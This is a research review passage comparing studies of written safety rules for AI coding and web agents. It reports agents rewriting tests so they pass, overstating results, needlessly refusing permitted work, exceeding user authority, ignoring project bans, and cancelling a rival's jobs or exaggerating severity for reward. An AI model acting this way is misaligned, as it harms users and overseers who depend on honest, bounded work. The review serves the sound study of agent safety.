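
Unsafe actions are harder to count than illegal moves, because someone has to judge whether each action did harm or exceeded the agent's authority. Few researchers have made that judgement for the same agent with and without written rules. *AgentGuard*, a system whose 15 rules come from 461 recorded failures of coding agents, provides the most direct comparison.

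### AgentGuard's rules and their results

Each of the 15 rules has five fields. One example comes from an agent that was asked to fix a bug without changing the tests but rewrote the failing test instead.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| When | The task calls for a fix to the code, and a test exposes the bug |
| Do not | Change the test to get around the failure |
| Unless | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test |
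| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again |
| Stage | Changing the project and checking the result |

The system reduced 461 failures to 15 rules by removing details such as file names and merging rules that called for the same response in the same situation. A general rule could replace a specific one only if it didn't forbid any additional legitimate work.

The rules fall into five groups, including running commands, changing the project and reporting results. Before using a tool, the agent itself selects the group that fits its current instruction and loads only the rule it needs. No external check stops the agent if it ignores the rules.

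The researchers tested the rules on 100 tasks that they had not used when writing the rules. Each task had several steps and one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a command that didn't exist or an ambiguous instruction. The agent had to deal with the problem properly and still finish the rest of the task. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without, for 600 runs in total.

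| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

"Abnormal" is broader than "unsafe" because it covers overstated reports as well as actions that exceed the task or damage the project, and the totals don't separate these. Still, the fall of 42.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.0 to 51.7) is large. In 41 of the 100 tasks, the agent behaved abnormally only without the rules, and in three it did so only with them. The rules raised the cost of a run by 2.5%, compared with about 20% for the rules files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested.

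The fall in completed legitimate work, from 49.0% to 42.0%, could be chance. The over-refusal is clearly not, since it occurred in 58 of the 300 runs with the rules and in none without them. Runs with no abnormal action rose from 93 without the rules to 220 with them, but complete successes among those runs rose only from 65 to 105. So the rules often turned a run with abnormal actions into one that did no damage but left some of the work undone.

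### Reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere

Three reviewers judged every run independently and mostly agreed, but they could tell which agent had received the rules because the text of the rules appeared in the records. Their agreement doesn't rule out bias, since all three may have expected the rules to help. The possible bias matters most for close calls, such as whether the agent should have asked a question before going ahead.

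The test tasks also suited the rules unusually well. They came from the same collection of documented failures as the tasks the rules were based on, so a coding agent had already failed on every one. All the runs used copies of a single software project. An agent doing ordinary work in a different project would presumably make fewer mistakes of these kinds, so the rules would have less to prevent. A stronger model might also handle more of the planted problems without help.

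The study had no group given neutral text instead of the rules. Extra text alone might explain a small part of the improvement, as the experiment by Nabi and colleagues suggests, but probably not 42 points. A short general warning would be a tougher comparison. Every task contained a trap, so one sentence warning that a step might be unsafe or impossible could have produced much of the same improvement as the 15 rules.

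The planted problems also make it hard to tell whether the rules would be worth having in everyday use. Let *q* be the share of tasks that contain such a problem, and *r* the rate at which the rules cause a needless refusal on the other tasks. Let *H* be the cost of an abnormal run and *R* the cost of a needless refusal. If the rules prevent nothing on problem-free tasks and the measured rates hold on the rest, the rules pay for themselves when

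$$q\,(0.423H - 0.193R) > (1-q)\,r\,R$$

Suppose that 1% of tasks contain a problem and the rules cause a needless refusal on 2% of the others. For the rules to be worthwhile, an abnormal run then has to do at least five times as much harm as a needless refusal. A deleted database easily meets that condition, but an overconfident report might not. The experiment can't be used to estimate *r*, the rate of needless refusals, because every task had a planted problem.

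### When rules damage permitted work

Safety rules can hinder an agent in ways other than making it refuse too much. In *GuardAgent*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an external check and compared it with the simpler method of writing the rules into the agent's system prompt. One agent answered questions from hospital records. Its prompt listed which databases physicians, nurses and administrators could see, and included an instruction to refuse requests for anything else. The other carried out tasks on websites under six rules, such as a ban on renting a car for a user without a driving licence.

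| Agent, running GPT-4 | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 90.7% | 3.2% |
| Websites | 58.0% | 71.0% |

The researchers picked requests that the agents handled correctly without the rules, so almost all of the shortfall in the last column appeared after the rules were added. Over-refusal explains less than a third of the hospital agent's shortfall. The published rates imply that, of 154 permitted requests, the agent refused about 45 and answered about five correctly. It attempted the remaining 104 or so but did not answer them correctly. This agent wrote code to search the databases, and the added rules apparently disrupted that work.

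The GPT-4 result is a reason to check permitted tasks for wrong answers as well as refusals, although GPT-4 is long out of date and the newer agent in *AgentGuard* lost far less of its legitimate work. The external check did not harm legitimate work, because it inspected what the agent produced without changing its prompt.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

An agent can exceed its authority without doing any obvious harm. A user might ask which emails could be deleted, and the agent might suggest some but also delete a few old promotions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark of 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of this kind. For each task, they listed in advance the actions that would exceed the user's authority and left those actions technically possible. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error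 and consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account.

The 6,864 runs covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97. The true rate could be higher, because the judge checked only for the actions listed for each task.

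The 19.2% figure is closer to a baseline for agents whose users haven't spelled out the limits than to the rate at which agents break written prohibitions. Most of the limits are only implied by the request, as when asking for suggestions implies that the agent shouldn't delete anything yet. When the researchers derived 242 tasks from the original 44, they did not allow any added text that named the forbidden action or warned against it. An explicit line such as "do not post from my account" might have prevented many of the violations, but the researchers didn't test that.

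The benchmark helps show which rules would be worth writing. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as an urgent-looking item next to the one the user asked about, and in 17.6% of runs when the material they read contained malicious instructions. A rule that only warns an agent about attacks would miss the ordinary pressures. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference to the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

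Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This makes "ask before doing anything the user did not request" an obvious rule to test. The rule might not produce the same benefit, though, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked on tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. The simulated user also answered every question and was told to refuse every forbidden proposal, whereas real users are sometimes away and can approve proposals without reading them.

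### Rules that require an agent to stop

Some open-source projects have written rules for coding agents. These rules may ban AI-generated contributions, require contributors to disclose AI help, require certain checks before submission, or reserve a step for a human. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested four agents on 106 tasks from 49 such projects.

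Without help, the agents never declined to work on a project that banned AI contributions. This 0% rate is weak evidence about prompt rules because the agents had rarely seen the ban. Across all rule types, they opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs. The researchers then copied the exact rule into AGENTS.md. The table shows compliance before and after this change, with each figure based on 25 to 30 valid runs.

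| Agent and model | Declined banned work | Disclosed AI use truthfully | Ran a required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% → 0% | 23% → 20% | 54% → 46% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% → 0% | 17% → 60% | 4% → 8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% → 10% | 40% → 76% | 92% → 92% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 0% | 37% → 77% | 42% → 42% |

Quoting the rule raised disclosure sharply for three of the four agents. It made no real difference to whether they ran the checks, and it led to only three refusals in 116 runs on banned work. Next, the researchers let agents finish without the quoted rule, and if an agent had broken the rule, they sent it one message that named the violation and asked it to fix the submission. Compliance with the required checks rose to between 90% and 100%. But agents withdrew banned work in only 13 of 117 cases, and GPT-5.5 never did so in 30. (The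 article's abstract says that no agent refused under any condition, which its own results contradict.)

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will add a step to their work but resist undoing it. The results fit that conclusion, but the agents may also have gone ahead because the user had asked for the fix, while the ban came from the project. They only saved their changes locally and drafted a description, so nothing had reached the project. An agent that prepared the fix and warned the user about the ban would still have failed under the scoring rule, though many users would find that response sensible.

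*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 823 policies from 12 projects and 8,000 runs. The policies cover matters such as coding style, tests and commit messages (the notes developers attach to each saved change), so few concern unsafe actions. Some agents received a web address for the policies and an instruction to look there first. The others received an instruction to read a local file containing all the project's policies. The first group retrieved policy text in only 12.6% of runs, so it is close to a baseline without rules.

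The local file raised average compliance from 55.7% to 64.4% in one harness and from 58.2% to 67.0% in the other, while task success fell by less than one point. The gains depended heavily on the type of policy. Compliance with commit conventions rose from 59.9% to 87.0% in the first harness. Agents can't guess these conventions, since Django requires an issue number in the message and Flask forbids one. Compliance with the programming language's style rules was already 84.0% and barely changed.

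Policies on AI-assisted contributions had the lowest compliance even with the file, at 26.6% and 30.7%, while three of Yang's agents had disclosure rates of 60% to 77%. Yang and colleagues quoted a single rule, but the policy files in the larger test contained up to 167 rules, so a disclosure rule may have been easier to overlook there. The two studies also used different models and policies, which may explain some or all of the gap.

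### The same assignment with a reward for breaking it

A written limit can hold in one situation and fail completely in another. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), two copies of a model each prepare a software release while competing for the same machines. Each agent has a written record of who owns which resources, but the system lets it cancel the other agent's jobs. Kanchi counted a violation whenever an agent changed something its rival owned.

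The experiment varied three things. The reward depended either on the agent's own result or on how it did relative to its rival. The prompt either listed actions on the rival's jobs among the agent's options or left them out, although the agent always had the tools to carry them out. It also either stated what such an action would gain or said nothing about it. With the relative reward, agent *i* received

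$$R_i = 50 + \frac{S_i - S_j}{2}$$

where *S* is an agent's score for its own release and *j* is the rival. If agent *i* is heading for a score of 0 and its rival for 100, its reward is 0. By cancelling the rival's job, it cuts the rival's score to 0 and raises its own reward to 50, even though its own release still fails.

| Reward | Rival's jobs listed | Gain stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
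|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The figures are the number of games with a violation, out of 52 for each combination of conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same assignment throughout, yet it committed no violations in some conditions and violated in every game of another. A compliance rate for a rule therefore means little without knowing what the agent stood to gain by breaking it. The study can't show whether the assignment prevented any violations, because every agent had one.

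Kanchi's result also suggests a drawback to listing legal moves in a game prompt, since the list may draw the agent's attention to moves the designer doesn't want it to make. In a team game, listing the option to take a teammate's gold, along with its value, might lead an agent to take the gold when it otherwise wouldn't have. Researchers would have to test this in an actual game, because Kanchi's two settings were simulations of office work.

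In the second setting, a queue of security incidents, Kanchi added an external check that refused any action on the rival's incident. Without the check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on the rival's incident in 27 of 40 games, and the rival missed an avoidable deadline in 15. The check reduced both numbers to zero. It couldn't stop an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident to move up the queue, because that action was within the agent's assignment. GLM-5 did this in two of 40 games with the check in place, though its rival still met the deadline. A prompt rule against exaggeration might help, but Kanchi didn't test one.

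### Why the studies disagree

Whether an agent obeys a rule probably depends a good deal on the kind of rule. *AgentGuard*'s rules forbid one way of doing a job and name another, so the agent can obey and still finish most of its work. Dhuri's ban on using an unauthorised access token, which OpenCode obeyed, also did not forbid the job itself. A ban on AI contributions requires the agent to abandon the job, and the agents that Yang and colleagues tested almost never did. A rule of that kind especially needs to include a safe alternative, such as explaining the ban to the user and asking what to do next.

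The incentives also differed: agents in the *AgentGuard* test gained nothing from carrying out the unsafe step except finishing the job as written, while Kanchi's agents could raise their reward by breaking the assignment. In 88% of the violations in the software-release setting, the agent referred in its reasoning to the reward formula or to its standing relative to the rival.

Newer models do better in some of these situations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never overstepped in 100 of Kanchi's games, including versions in which older models usually did. Opus 5.5 may have realised that it was being tested, which makes its results harder to interpret. The two models cited harm or fairness in about 88% of their explanations for holding back, but mentioned whose job it was in only about 28%. So they might still ignore a written limit when breaking it would hurt nobody.

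More capable agents don't always show more restraint. GPT-5.5 was the most reliable of Yang's agents at running the required checks but the least likely to withdraw banned work. The harness also affects the result. In the authorisation benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another.

Finally, the studies score violations differently. *AgentGuard* marks a run as abnormal if it contains at least one bad action, while Dang and colleagues report the share of applicable policies that an agent followed. In their runs that fixed the bug, an average of 22.6 policies applied, and the local file cut the average number of violations from 7.7 to 6.6. If they had scored whole runs as *AgentGuard* does, nearly every run would probably have failed with or without the file, and the rules would have appeared to have no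 effect.
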